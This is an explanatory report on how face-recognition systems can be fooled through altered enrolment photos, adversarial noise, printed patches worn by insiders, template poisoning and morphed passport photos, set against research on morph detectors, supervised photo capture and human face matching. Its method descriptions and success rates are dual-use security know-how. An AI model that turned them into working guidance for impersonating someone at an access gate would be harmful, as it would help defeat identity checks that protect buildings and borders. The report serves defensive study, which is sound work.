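The McAfee team changed facial features, such as head shape and eye placement, rather than adding faint noise, although noise could in principle meet both conditions. An embedding reflects features like these more than individual pixels. Because other matchers have learned to rely on similar features, the team hoped they would make the same mistake. Altered features should also survive resizing and compression better than faint noise.

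The team trained a generative network to turn pictures of one person into pictures of the other. A discriminator checked whether the results looked real, and an open-source version of FaceNet identified whose face they showed. Early pictures were crude blends of the two faces. After a couple of hundred rounds of training, the team had pictures they thought would pass as passport photos.

The test covered two people, with about 1,500 images of each taken from live video, and one open-source matcher. In recorded demonstrations, an ordinary camera stood in for the passport scanner. The matcher rejected the attacker when it compared him with a real photo of the accomplice, but accepted him with the altered one. It rejected a third man against the same altered photo, so the photo didn't match everybody.

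These demonstrations show that the method can work for one pair of people, but without a success rate they don't show how often it would work for others. The team also used a fairly weak matcher, a version of FaceNet that they measured at about 95% accuracy, compared with the published 99.63%. They never tried a deployed system, though Steve Povolny, who led the research, told the trade publication IFSEC Insider that they would have loved access to one. CyberHoot's *Facial Recognition Takes A Step Back* also quotes him as saying he thinks the attack is less likely to work if the passport office scans a printed photo mailed in by the applicant.

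Chick and colleagues expected a person would probably notice that the attacker and the accomplice were different people, so the attack targets gates where nobody compares the traveller with the photo.

Even without a guard, an operator might be able to block these photos simply by comparing each upload with the employee's live face before storing it. In the team's plot of the embeddings, the altered pictures of the accomplice are among the real pictures of the attacker, well away from the accomplice's unaltered ones. A matcher that accepts the attacker against such a photo would presumably reject the accomplice. This check wouldn't stop a morph, which matches both people.

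### How often imperceptible noise succeeds

Li and colleagues measured pixel noise across many pairs of people. They attacked VGG-Face, a network that chooses from a fixed list of 2,622 celebrities, and they knew everything about it. Their measure of noise between the original picture *x* and the altered picture *x*′ was

σ = √[ (1/*M*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)² ]

where *M* is the number of pixels times the number of colour channels, and values run from 0 to 255. They judged noise above 2 to be easy to see, though they didn't test this on volunteers.

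| Attempted impersonation | Highest noise allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any person as any other | 1.5 | 10.4% |
| Young white man as another young white man | 1.5 | 25.7% |
| Any person as any other | 2 | 39.9% |
| Young white man as a young black man | 2 | 31.9% |
| Any person as any other, same noise on two photos | 2 | 2.3% |
| Any person as any other, same noise on three photos | 2 | 0.6% |

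Sharif and colleagues had reported success in every attempt against a network trained on the same number of celebrities, with an average change of only 1.7. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Sharif's group counted every success, however much noise it took, while Li and colleagues counted only those with noise below a limit. Li and colleagues also used a measure that gives extra weight to large changes.

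Success depended heavily on who was attacking. With noise of up to 2, one white actress could pass for 58% of the people on the list, an Asian man for 17.7% and an Indian man for 6.5%. Li and colleagues suspect this is because most of the celebrities on the list are white. An attacker who can choose an accomplice would do better than the averages in the table.

The drop from 39.9% to 2.3% when the same noise had to work on two photos is a problem for anyone trying to alter a live image, because the face at a gate never looks exactly the same twice. It offers little protection at enrolment, where an attacker asked for three photos can calculate separate noise for each. The 39.9% figure applies to a single upload, and even that assumes full knowledge of the network.

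Without such knowledge, the attack failed. Li and colleagues took 10,000 pictures designed to mislead VGG-Face and showed them to AlexNet, an older network retrained on the same celebrities. AlexNet misidentified most of them, but never as the intended person. Random guesses among the 2,622 names would have picked the intended person about four times. Noise that disrupts recognition may therefore not help produce a particular wrong answer. But Li and colleagues tried only one other network, and they hadn't designed the noise to work on other networks.

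In another test, VGG-Face still matched all 100 altered pictures to the target after they had been put through three standard noise filters. Blurring worked better in the 2025 challenge, probably because noise designed on one matcher is more fragile when used against another. Operators can't rely on a filter to remove the noise from pictures uploaded by someone who knows the matcher.

### Better transfer since 2020

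Attackers have since become much better at impersonating people to matchers they cannot inspect. In *Adv-TGD*, Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026) compared eleven methods on four matchers, using 2,000 pairs of people. For their own method, they adjusted a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, until three matchers matched the face it generated to the target. They then tested the picture on the fourth matcher. The table gives success rates for some of the methods.

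| Change to the photo | Year of method | Average for four matchers | FaceNet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4% | 1% |
| Calculated noise | 2019 | 41% | 14% |
| Calculated noise | 2021 | 50% | 48% |
| Calculated noise | 2024 | 70% | 57% |
| Simulated make-up | 2025 | 83% | 66% |
| Facial features | 2025 | 80% | 63% |
| Facial features | 2026 | 86% | 63% |

The AlexNet result is out of date. As the McAfee team expected, changing features works better than adding noise, but noise attacks have also improved a lot. Progress against FaceNet seems to have slowed, with the three newest methods all at about two thirds. In *DiffAttack* (2026), the same two researchers let the changes spread over the whole picture instead of just the face, and got nearly the same average, 85%.

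These rates would be lower at a well-run door. The researchers set each threshold to give 1 false match in 100, which is 100 times as lenient as the lobby gate's 1 in 10,000. Unaltered photos already matched the target 4% of the time, and nearly 14% of the time on one matcher with one set of photos. All the tests used image files. To judge how well the altered pictures preserved the originals, the researchers compared the whole images mathematically, including the background. An enrolment officer looks at the face, and a change to the jaw or eyes could make it look like somebody else's while barely affecting such a measure.

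Transfer also depends on the software around the matcher. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, kept the matcher the same and changed only the detector that finds and crops the face. In the worst case for the attacker, this cut the success rate from 100% to 22%, but with many other pairs of detectors it stayed above 90%. They tested dodging. Impersonation is probably at least as sensitive to cropping, because the altered photograph has to match one particular wrong person. They also found that designing the noise for several detectors at once recovered up to 27 percentage points of the lost success rate, so an unusual detector is a modest defence.

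Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, took a different approach. They generated new faces that look plainly unlike the target, for example by having a different gender, and yet match the target. Their explanation is geometric. If an embedding has *d* numbers, the faces that share an attribute such as being male fill a region with fewer dimensions, *k*. For a random target, the closest point in that region has a typical cosine similarity of about

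√(*k*/*d*)

With *d* = 512 and *k* = 128, this is 0.5. Many matchers accept anything above about 0.34, so a man's face could match a given woman's.

More than 93% of these faces fooled a commercial face comparison service at its default threshold. At most 13.7% got past the much stricter threshold that the vendor suggests for police use. The attack relied on similarity scores that the service returned, which a gate wouldn't normally reveal.

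Kim and colleagues also tested a deployed system, which the McAfee team had not been able to do. They uploaded generated faces as profile pictures to a large dating service and then passed its live face check with their own faces, even though the pictures differed from them in traits such as gender. This is close to the badge scenario, except that the generated faces only had to look like plausible people, whereas an employee's photo has to look like that employee to anyone who knows them.

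Defences against changed features are less developed than those against noise. In *StyleAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) say they know of no established defence against general edits of this kind, such as small changes to age, expression or pose. They trained matchers on faces that a generator had edited to mislead the matchers. In the best case, this raised the share of people the matcher still recognised under attack by 28.6 percentage points, compared with at most 6 for defences designed for other attacks. Against another group's attack, which they had not used in training, the best gain was 46.3 points. These figures are best cases for dodging, so a door owner can't infer from them how much harder impersonation would become.

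The pictures in that other attack contained hidden pixel noise as well as visible edits, and compressing them made the attack much less effective. Some of the success that researchers attribute to altered features may therefore come from noise.

Shapira and colleagues regard a detector for edited pictures as only a complement to a robust matcher, partly because many harmless photos have been through a beauty filter and rejecting them all would burden honest users. This objection is weaker at enrolment than at the gate, because an employee whose filtered portrait is rejected only has to retake it once, with nobody waiting behind them.

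### An insider who enrols for other people

In the McAfee scenario, the accomplice uploads an altered file. *UniID*, a paper by Wu, Cheng and colleagues at the 2024 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS), describes an attack that also works when a camera takes the enrolment photo. An insider, someone entitled to enrol, wears a printed patch on the face for the photo. Later, the insider and one or more outsiders can all get in under the insider's identity with nothing on their faces.

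The insider and the outsiders cooperate, and the outsiders supply photos of themselves. None of them can edit the database or the matcher. Wu and colleagues considered both an insider who knows the matcher completely and one who sees only its decisions. They assumed the insider either uploads a photo or has it taken when no guard is paying attention.

The patch moves the insider's stored embedding towards the middle of the group. If *V*′ is the insider with the patch, *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the outsiders and *f* turns a picture into an embedding, the attack succeeds when

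cos(*f*(*V*′), *f*(*A*ᵢ)) > *T* for every outsider *i*

and the insider's own face still matches too. In one example, with a threshold of 0.24, two outsiders scored 0.20 and 0.18 against the insider's normal photo. Against the photo with the patch, they scored 0.43 and 0.31. Two pictures of the insider dropped from 0.99 and 0.66 to 0.89 and 0.57, still far above the threshold. The check that should catch the McAfee picture, comparing the enrolment photo with the employee's live face, would miss this one.

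The attack usually fails for a randomly chosen group of outsiders. An attempt counts as a success only if the matcher accepts every outsider in the group. In a first trial with one insider and ten randomly chosen outsiders, the attack worked for 9 of the 10 individuals but only 10 of the 45 possible pairs, 4 of the 120 groups of three and no larger groups. Wu and colleagues then picked outsiders whose embeddings were close to the insider's and to one another's, which gave the results below.

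| Test | One outsider | Two outsiders | Three outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six matchers, full knowledge, image files | 99% | 87% | 69% |
| Three matchers, no knowledge, image files | 96% | 71% | 34% |
| Commercial system A, image files | 81% | 45% | 20% |
| Commercial system B, image files | 86% | 27% | 12% |
| Commercial system A, patch worn by volunteers | 87% | 41% | 2% or less |
| Commercial system B, patch worn by volunteers | 86% | 47% | 2% or less |

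For a single outsider, the attack worked about as well with a real patch as in image files, which is unusual for physical attacks. One reason may be that the patch has to work in only one photo, taken while the insider holds still. Later visitors have bare faces, which matchers recognise well. However, the test used only 20 volunteers, 15 of them men and all aged 20 to 30, so they may have looked more alike than the staff of a typical building. In very bright light, the success rate dropped to around 10%.

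Wu and colleagues ran the two commercial systems as software in a laboratory, at the vendors' recommended thresholds, and didn't enrol anyone at a working building. To find out whether an insider could do so, they asked 52 people who had used face authentication how they had enrolled. Just over half had uploaded a photo at least once, and about 85% said nobody had supervised them. The survey was small and relied on memory, and uploads are nearly always unsupervised. Still, the results suggest that the attack's main assumption is realistic.

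### Defences against a corrupted reference

Raising the threshold gives limited protection. On one of the weaker matchers, the attack could still work at a threshold of 0.6, where the matcher rejected nearly 40% of legitimate users. A better matcher helps more. With full knowledge and image files from one dataset, groups of four outsiders succeeded 86% of the time against a small network trained on about 10,000 people, and 16% of the time against a larger network trained on more data. The larger network hardly helped against single outsiders.

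Wu and colleagues propose training matchers to separate people more widely, and adding older, hand-designed measures of texture and shape, which they believe such attacks don't affect. They also suggest checking enrolment photos for patches. When they tried existing detection methods, the attack still worked 79% of the time for a single outsider. Those methods came from general image classification, so a detector trained on faces might do better. A person should spot the patch much more easily, since it is large and printed. Wu and colleagues list its visibility as a limitation of their attack. Supervised photo capture would probably stop most insiders from trying.

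Their remaining proposal is to combine several matchers. Li and colleagues recommended the same thing in 2020, when none of their pictures had transferred as intended. The case for it is weaker now that attackers design for many matchers at once, and Wu and colleagues used eleven. If the two commercial systems made independent mistakes, requiring both to accept would cut the success rate for two outsiders in image files to about 12%, from 45% on one system and 27% on the other. But a patch that misleads one system is probably more likely than average to mislead the other, so the real figure would be higher.

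### Why a corrupted reference outlasts a single visit

An attacker who relies on a disguise needs it to work on every visit. If it works 70% of the time, the chance that it works ten times in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, and any failure may bring a guard. An attacker who submits an altered enrolment photo faces most of the risk on the day of enrolment, because the operator stores the photo or its embedding and uses it for every later comparison until somebody replaces it.

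The usual checks at the gate are little help once an altered photograph has been enrolled. The badge is genuine, the face in front of the camera is real and uncovered, and it scores above the threshold, so the log records an ordinary visit by employee 1147.

An insider could also let somebody in by holding a door open, which requires no image manipulation, but the insider has to be there. An altered enrolment photograph lets the outsider enter alone and return later, though investigators could use the log to trace the entry to the insider if anything goes missing.

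Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems*, removed the limit on the number of outsiders. In their version, the insider enrols while wearing a printed pattern, and anyone who later wears the same pattern can pass as the insider. The insider doesn't need photos of these people or to know who they will be. The success rate reached 100% in the best physical tests, which included devices with liveness checks. The outsiders have to wear the pattern each time, which gives a guard or a patch detector another chance to catch them. The UniID attack avoids that risk but works only for a small group, because Chen and colleagues note that its success falls to almost nothing with ten outsiders.

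An attacker can corrupt a face template (the reference data stored for each user) even if the enrolment photo was clean, because some systems update the template with recent live images to keep up as people age or grow beards. *Biometric Backdoors* (2019) describes how an attacker can exploit these updates by submitting altered samples until the template matches the attacker's own face. The change is hard to detect and gives lasting access. The paper also presents a method for detecting such poisoning without blocking legitimate updates. An operator who takes every photo on its own premises but leaves automatic updating switched on would still need a defence of this kind.

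An operator who suspects that a reference photo has been altered could replace it with a new one. If the system keeps live images, the operator could also compare the faces it has accepted as employee 1147 with one another, because two people can both match a reference that lies between them without matching each other. Wu and colleagues didn't test this, and it would require storing more pictures of everyone who works in the building.

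## Morphed photographs that match two people

Comparing an uploaded photo with the employee's live face might have exposed the McAfee picture, but it doesn't expose a morph, a blend of two faces that matches both people. *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) first described how two people could use a morphed photo to share a passport. A friend with a clean record applies for the passport, and a man wanted by the police then travels on it, much as in McAfee's later scenario.

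The passport is genuine, so it will pass every optical and electronic check at the gate, as Ferrara and Franco (2022) point out in *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing*. The same is true of a badge issued with a morphed photo.

The original experiment used only 14 morphs, made from photographs of eight people, according to Venkatesh, Ramachandra and colleagues (2020) in *Face Morphing Attack Generation & Detection*. In 2018, a German activist obtained a passport with a photo that included the face of Federica Mogherini, then the European Union's foreign policy chief. Biometric Update's *Bias and morphing remain challenges in face biometrics but measures are improving* describes a group of passengers on one flight in 2020 who had paid between 15,000 and 30,000 euros for passports with morphed photos. The group had already passed through automatic gates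 when a Polish border guard became suspicious of one passenger.

### A point between two faces

Suppose the embeddings of employee 1147 and an outsider point in directions 80 degrees apart. The cosine of 80 degrees is 0.17, so a gate with a threshold of 0.3 rejects the outsider when it compares them with the employee's ordinary reference photo. The direction halfway between the two embeddings is 40 degrees from each. The cosine of 40 degrees is 0.77, so an image whose embedding pointed that way would match both people.

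*Worst-Case Morphs* (2021) uses its title as the name for such an image. For two faces separated by an angle θ, the similarity of the midpoint to each of them is

cos(θ/2) = √[(1 + cos θ)/2]

This helps explain why a more accurate matcher isn't necessarily better at rejecting morphs. Training pushes the embeddings of different people apart, typically to about 90 degrees, where their similarity is 0. But the midpoint between two such embeddings is only 45 degrees from each, so it scores 0.71 against both people. To reject a morph at that midpoint, an owner would have to set the threshold above 0.71. That would turn away many employees at the lobby gate, where they mostly score between 0.5 and 0.9 against their own photos.

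The blend can be uneven. A point 20 degrees from the employee and 60 degrees from the outsider scores 0.94 against the employee and 0.50 against the outsider, which is enough for both to pass. Ferrara and Franco show an uneven morph that is almost indistinguishable from the applicant, and report that it still contains enough of the other person to fool commercial matchers.

Real morphs only approximate the chosen point. A computer can easily calculate the midpoint of two embeddings, but the attacker needs a photograph. *Approximating Optimal Morphing Attacks using Template Inversion* (2024) calls the ideal embedding "in principle only a theoretical construct" because converting it back into an image is difficult. The paper attempts this conversion with networks trained to turn a matcher's embeddings back into images. Most morphing software blends the pictures themselves, or blends two faces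 inside an image generator, without using embeddings. The average of two pictures generally doesn't have the average of their embeddings. A different matcher will also map the same morph to a different point.

The outsider can still match when the live image varies. If a turned head moved the outsider's embedding 40 degrees in an unrelated direction, the similarity to the midpoint would fall from 0.77 to 0.77 × 0.77, or about 0.59, still well above 0.3.

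NIST's *FATE MORPH*, a continuing test of morphs and morph detectors, measures a matcher's vulnerability as the share of morphs that match both of the people blended into them, at a threshold giving 1 false match in 10,000. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* reports results that Mei Ngan, who works on the test, presented at a workshop in May 2026. Over seven years, five leading vendors had greatly reduced how often their matchers rejected two photos of the same person, but the matchers' vulnerability to morphs had improved little, if at all. NIST hopes that matchers able to tell twins apart would also reject morphs. That seems plausible, since both tasks require a matcher to reject faces that are very similar but not the same. However, such a matcher might also reject more people who have aged since their photo.

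### Looking for traces in the photo alone

An office that receives a photo by post or upload may have no trusted picture of the applicant to compare it with. It can use single-image detection, in which software examines the submitted photo for signs of blending. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), NIST's guidance for organisations considering morph detection, describes visible signs such as odd shapes around the irises and nostrils or patches of skin that differ in colour and texture. Retouching can remove these, so many detectors also look for statistical traces too fine for a person to see.

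The main weakness of single-image detection is that different morphing programs leave different traces. When NIST announced the guidance in August 2025, it reported that the best detectors caught up to 100% of morphs, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, if they had been trained on examples from the same morphing software. On morphs from unfamiliar software, detection could fall well below 40%. The announcement gives no separate false-alarm rate for the lower figure, but the comparison makes most sense if it is also 1%.

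Even the lower figure may be an improvement. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 4*, Ngan, Grother and colleagues (2020) found that single-image detectors generally missed more than 88% of morphs at a false alarm rate of 1%. The exception was a detector from the University of Bologna, which missed only 5% of one set of morphs, but that set was made with software the same university had developed.

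NIST's current results table, last updated in January 2026, ranks detectors by the share of morphs they miss when they wrongly flag only 0.3% of genuine photos. A detector usually catches fewer morphs at this stricter setting than at 1%, and never more, so a buyer can't fairly compare one vendor's figure at 1% with a rival's place in the table.

A morph's maker can also attack the detector directly. In *Adversarially Perturbed Wavelet-based Morphed Face Generation*, O'Haire, Soleymani and colleagues (2021) trained a detector on 4,000 morphs until it was nearly perfect, then added faint calculated noise to new morphs so that the detector would classify them as genuine photos. Given a random morph and a random genuine photo, a detector that guessed would rate the morph as more suspicious 50% of the time. With the noise added, the trained detector did so 67% of the time on one set of photographs,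 24% on another and 2% on a third. By a standard measure of image similarity, the altered morphs were almost identical to the unaltered ones.

This was a white-box attack on one detector, and O'Haire and colleagues didn't test whether the noise would mislead other detectors. The result is still a reason not to trust a detector whose parameters are public. The noise had little effect on the matcher they used, a version of FaceNet, which could tell these morphs from genuine photos about as well as it could tell ordinary morphs from them.

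### What happens after printing and scanning

In many countries, applicants still submit a paper photograph, which the passport office scans. Printing breaks the picture into dots of ink, and scanning blurs and resamples it. This can hide the traces that morph detectors rely on, just as it hides faint calculated noise.

In October 2026, Paulo, Proença and Neves measured how printing and scanning affect morph detectors in *Printed and Scanned*. They printed and scanned 5,687 images, made up of 204 genuine photographs and 5,483 morphs produced by six methods. They then ran eight single-image detectors, all trained only on digital images, on both the digital and the scanned versions.

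The same researchers developed one of the eight detectors. *FD-MAD* (2026) describes how it analyses the fine repeating patterns in different parts of the face, and reports that it perfectly separated one type of morph, made with a diffusion model, from genuine photographs. The table gives each detector's equal error rate, averaged over the six methods, at the higher of two scanning resolutions.

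| Detector | What it is | Digital images | Printed and scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfMAD++ | Large network trained on simulated blending flaws | 1.06% | 7.27% |
| FD-MAD | Analysis of fine repeating patterns | 5.10% | 77.51% |
| OrthoMAD | Network that tries to separate the two identities | 8.70% | 32.78% |
| Inception-MAD | Small neural network | 9.66% | 31.25% |
| MADation, smaller version | Adapted general-purpose image network | 11.89% | 53.56% |
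| MADation, larger version | Adapted general-purpose image network | 11.95% | 35.59% |
| MixFaceNet-MAD | Small neural network | 12.83% | 36.83% |
| PCA-MAD | Older statistical analysis of texture | 26.82% | 60.03% |
| Average | | 11.00% | 41.85% |

An average of 41.85% is close to useless, since guessing would give 50%. FD-MAD accounts for some of the increase. Without it, the average after printing would be about 37%. Scan resolution hardly mattered, with an average of 41.72% at the lower setting. A second scanner gave averages of about 39% and 40%.

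FD-MAD had an equal error rate of 100% for three of the six morphing methods, meaning that it rated every printed morph as more genuine than every printed photograph of a real person. Reversing its verdicts would have sorted those pictures perfectly, so printing had not erased the difference between the morphs and the real photographs, at least in this collection. A detector trained on printed pictures might learn to use that difference. Paulo and colleagues recommend training on real or simulated prints. They find it encouraging that SelfMAD++, which was trained on simulated blending flaws instead of the traces of particular programs, held up best.

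The error rate also depended on the type of morph. After printing, it averaged between 23% and 37% for the three methods that blend pictures directly, and between 52% and 61% for the three that blend faces inside an image generator. The error rate for diffusion morphs, which had been among the easiest to detect in digital form, rose from 5.78% to 60.73%.

Printing did not make the morphs much worse at fooling matchers. Paulo and colleagues tested the morphs on four matchers, including ArcFace. At a false match rate of 1%, the matchers accepted between 93.5% and 100% of the printed morphs, depending on the matcher and the morphing method. At 0.1%, they accepted between 81% and 99.5%. In one case, printing raised ArcFace's acceptance of a type of morph from 71% to 89% at the 0.1% rate. The researchers suggest that printing smooths away unnatural detail while leaving the broad structure of the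 face, which matters most for matching.

Both thresholds are more lenient than the lobby gate's 1 in 10,000, so fewer morphs might pass there. The study also used only one printer and had only 204 genuine photographs for estimating false alarms. Printing and scanning had already caused errors in NIST's 2020 test, where they made most detectors flag genuine photographs as morphs. FD-MAD made the opposite error and missed morphs. An office therefore can't assume that a detector confused by scanned photos will flag too many rather than too few, and should test it on photos that have been through its own scanner.

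### Detection with a trusted live image

A gate has a live image of the person using the document, which the passport office may lack. Two-image detection, also called differential detection, compares the suspect photo with a second picture known to be genuine. It usually builds on face recognition and relies more on identity than on blending flaws, so it depends less on which software produced the morph.

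In the worked example, the morph scored 0.77 against either person. A good photo of the employee alone might score 0.9 against the same live image. Both scores pass the gate's threshold, but 0.77 is unusually low for a genuine pair and far too high for strangers, which suggests a morph. Ngan and Grother warn that ageing, injury, surgery or a poor picture can also lower a genuine pair's score, particularly when the photos are ten years apart.

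In August 2025, NIST reported that the best two-image detectors caught between 72% and 90% of morphs, across both publicly available and private morphing software. At the May 2026 workshop, Ngan put a false-alarm rate on the lower figure, saying that a leading detector catches about 72% while wrongly flagging 1 genuine photo in 100. NIST's announcement doesn't give a rate for the 90%, so detectors may not reach that figure with equally few false alarms. Two-image detection has clearly improved since 2020, when every detector missed a very high share of morphs at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100. The best one missed at most 16%, but only when it was allowed to flag 1 genuine photo in 10.

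Such a detector turns away some genuine travellers. Ngan and Grother suggest that a border agency might compensate by making the matcher slightly less strict, though it would then accept more ordinary impostors. The agency could also skip morph detection for passports from countries that photograph applicants in person.

### Five morphs among 10,000 badges

Suppose a large employer holds 10,000 badge photos that staff uploaded themselves, and 5 of them are morphs. The employer compares each photo with a recent live image from its gates, using a detector that catches 72% of morphs at 1% false alarms. On average, the detector flags

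- 5 × 0.72 = 3.6 morphs
- 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100 genuine photos

That makes about 104 flagged photos, of which about 4, or roughly 1 in 29, are morphs. A detector that caught 90% of morphs at the same false-alarm rate would raise this only to 4.5 morphs among about 104 flagged photos. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help more. At the 0.3% rate used in NIST's results table, only about 30 genuine photos would be flagged, though the detector would probably also miss more morphs.

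Even with no morphs, the detector would flag about 100 photos, so the employer can't tell from the number of flags whether it has a problem. The 5 in 10,000 is only an assumption. Christoph Busch, a biometrics researcher, says nobody knows how common morphs are, according to Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing*. In a survey at a NIST conference, 10 of 112 respondents said they had seen more than 200 morphing incidents in 2024, and another 6 said they had seen at least 50. *NIST Symposium*, a 2024 set of slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson, cites more than 40 cases in Slovenia since 2020 and more than 1,000 reported across the European Union. These counts leave out morphs that nobody noticed.

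Ngan and Grother advise organisations to choose a detection threshold that produces no more flags than their staff can investigate. At 15 minutes each, the 104 cases would take 26 hours to investigate. That is manageable once, but running the detector at the gate every morning would stop about 20 honest employees a day if 2,000 people arrived. Ngan suggests that operators could begin by running detectors in the background and investigating the flags afterwards.

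An investigator can look for a mole or scar that appears in only one of the two pictures, compare the shape of the ears, or check the image file for a record of editing software. The most useful step is probably to take a new, good photograph of the employee. If a badly lit live image caused the flag, the reference photo should score much better against the new picture. A morph's score should stay low, even though the two recent pictures match each other well.

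Searching the other stored photos can also help, because a morph may match two people, each with a score that is high but lower than usual. At a building, this only works if both people in the morph are enrolled, and an outsider who shares an employee's badge usually isn't.

### Taking the photograph under supervision

Once the employer has a trustworthy new picture, it can store that one and discard the old photo. This is why NIST recommends keeping morphs out from the start, and why the first method in its guidance is to photograph the applicant in person with a trusted attendant present, so the applicant cannot submit a morphed photo.

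Ngan and Grother rank unattended photo booths lower. A booth can send photos straight to the issuing office without giving the applicant access to the file, but it needs presentation attack detection because someone could otherwise show its camera a morph on a screen.

Norway and Sweden were photographing passport applicants in person by 2024, according to Grother and colleagues' slides, while Finland and France relied on certified photographers. The United States and many other countries still accepted photos that applicants supplied.

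Germany stopped accepting paper photos for passport and identity card applications on 1 May 2025. According to the Federal Ministry of the Interior, applicants can use a machine at the public office or go to a photo studio, which must upload the picture through a secure channel. The studio gives the customer a printed code that the office uses to find the file. *Digitales Passbild erforderlich*, a notice from Brandenburg's state government, adds that private phone photos are not acceptable. The ministry's stated reason for the change is the risk of forged photos, and a notice from the city of Siegen specifically mentions morphing.

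A picture from an office machine costs the applicant 6 euros, according to heise online's *Digital photos only*. A paper published by the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, argues that photo studios generally can't cover their costs at that price and must also pay for the certified cloud service that transmits the pictures.

Siegen warned that its machines would probably not be ready on the first day because of late deliveries. Staff must be able to see the machines at all times, which ruled out many lobbies and waiting areas that had space for them. By October 2025, the state-owned printer had installed its devices at about 5,500 locations, Biometric Update reports, but only about half of the photos in August had been taken on site. The rest came from a digital camera, a scan or the cloud.

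In thinly populated countries, the main burden may be the applicant's journey. Ngan and Grother suggest authorising trained and vetted photographers at places such as post offices and town halls. Supervision also doesn't remove morphed photos from documents already in use. A ten-year passport issued with a morphed photo in April 2025 could remain valid until 2035. A country that photographs its own citizens in person also still has to admit travellers from countries that don't.

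An employer has an easier task, because its staff come to the building anyway and the employer can replace every old reference photo. At the German fee of 6 euros, new photos for all 10,000 badge holders would cost 60,000 euros and take a few minutes of each person's time. Retaking only the 104 flagged photos would cost 624 euros but would leave, on average, one or two of the five morphs on file.

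## Guards comparing a face with a photograph

The McAfee team expected that a guard would probably stop a traveller using their altered passport photo. That is reasonable if the guard knows the employee whose badge a visitor is using, because people recognise friends and colleagues very accurately. They are much worse at deciding whether a stranger is the person in a photograph (unfamiliar face matching), and many don't realise how much worse.

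### Passport officers at their own desks

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, tested 49 officers at the Sydney passport office. The officers' main job was to decide whether applicants were entitled to a passport, and they had done it for more than eight years on average. All but three had taken a short course on comparing faces part by part.

For the first test, 30 of the officers sat at their desks on a normal working day while 34 students went from desk to desk as applicants. Each student handed over a card with a code number. When the officer typed in the code, a laptop showed a photo for ten seconds, either of that student or of another student who looked similar. The students couldn't see the screen, so their behaviour couldn't reveal whether the photo was theirs.

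The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine photos and accepted 14% of the photos of someone else. In some ways the test was easier than real work. The genuine photos were only a few days old, and the researchers had to pick each false photo from a diverse group of about 17 students of the same sex. Someone looking for a badge to borrow could search more widely for a lookalike.

At these rates, a guard checking 2,000 employees each morning would wrongly stop 120 of them and let in one in seven impostors. The lobby gate's false match rate was 1 in 10,000, but that rate is for strangers paired at random, so the true gap between the guard and the gate is smaller than it looks.

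Two years later, White and colleagues asked the same students for new photographs, and 21 sent them. Officers and a separate group of student volunteers compared the new pictures with the two-year-old ones and with photos from the students' official documents, this time with no time limit. Overall, the two groups recognised only 70.9% of the genuine pairs and rejected 89.4% of the false ones. The officers took much longer to decide than the volunteers, but were more accurate only at recognising a person from their official document.

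The third test was the standard Glasgow Face Matching Test, which has 40 pairs of photos. Half of the pairs show the same person, photographed minutes apart with different cameras. The officers got 79.2% right, compared with 81.3% for the general population.

People seem to reject more genuine holders when the photograph is older. *Individual differences in emotion regulation and face recognition* describes experiments in which people recognised 91.2% of matching pairs when both photos came from the same day and 76.7% when they were months apart. Replacing old badge photos would therefore help an employer's guards as well as remove morphed ones.

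Richard Kemp, one of the researchers in Sydney, had found much higher error rates in a London supermarket almost twenty years earlier. His team sent 44 students with photo credit cards to six regular cashiers, who knew that some of the cards would be false. The Independent's *Photo-cards lose credit* (1995) reports that the cashiers accepted 64% of cards showing somebody similar to the shopper and 35% of those showing somebody who looked different. They also rejected 14% of the valid cards. A lobby guard checking small badge photos while people queue may be closer to the cashiers' position than to the passport officers'. Some banks said at the time that photo cards had reduced fraud, which could be true even if cashiers were bad at checking them, because the photos might deter thieves.

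### Experience, training and natural ability

White and colleagues found no link between an officer's years in the job and accuracy on any of their three tests. Each test had about 30 officers, so the study could have missed a small benefit from experience. But *Photo ID verification remains challenging despite years of practice* reports the same result for more than 800 notaries, who routinely check identity before witnessing signatures. The notaries did about as well as bank tellers and undergraduates.

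A likely reason is that officers seldom find out about their mistakes. An officer who accepts an impostor usually never hears about it, so cannot learn from it.

Wirth and Carbon (2017), however, found in *An easy game for frauds?* that German officers outperformed novices at matching faces to passports. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, cite another study, with 204 participants, in which passport officers did better than novices. Forensic examiners, who compare faces slowly and in detail for investigations and courts, have also outperformed students on several tests.

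Some of these advantages may come from motivation. *Solving the Border Control Problem* reports that forensic specialists beat students on all three tests, but beat colleagues who didn't compare faces for a living on only one of them. Students often take part to earn course credit and may stop trying when a task gets hard. The forensic results are also weak evidence about guards, who have a few seconds for each face and far less training.

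Individuals differed much more than groups did. Some of the Sydney officers made no mistakes on a test, while a significant proportion scored below 70% (guessing would give 50%). White and colleagues therefore recommend choosing staff by their ability to match faces. The officers' scores on the Glasgow test correlated moderately with how well they had caught impostors at their desks (a rank correlation of 0.43), so even a test lasting a few minutes might help an employer choose. The scores didn't predict how often an officer wrongly rejected genuine applicants, probably because few officers did so often.

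An employer can't rely on asking applicants whether they are good with faces. According to *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*, people have limited insight into their own ability, and neither experience nor expert status predicts it well. Weatherford and colleagues add that the most able people, known as super-recognisers, may not want a job checking badges.

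The case for training is weaker. The Sydney officers were taught to compare features, and White and colleagues note that an earlier evaluation of such courses also found no benefit. Telling trainees after each answer whether they were right has produced modest improvements, though it can make them less accurate when impostors are rare.

### When almost every badge is genuine

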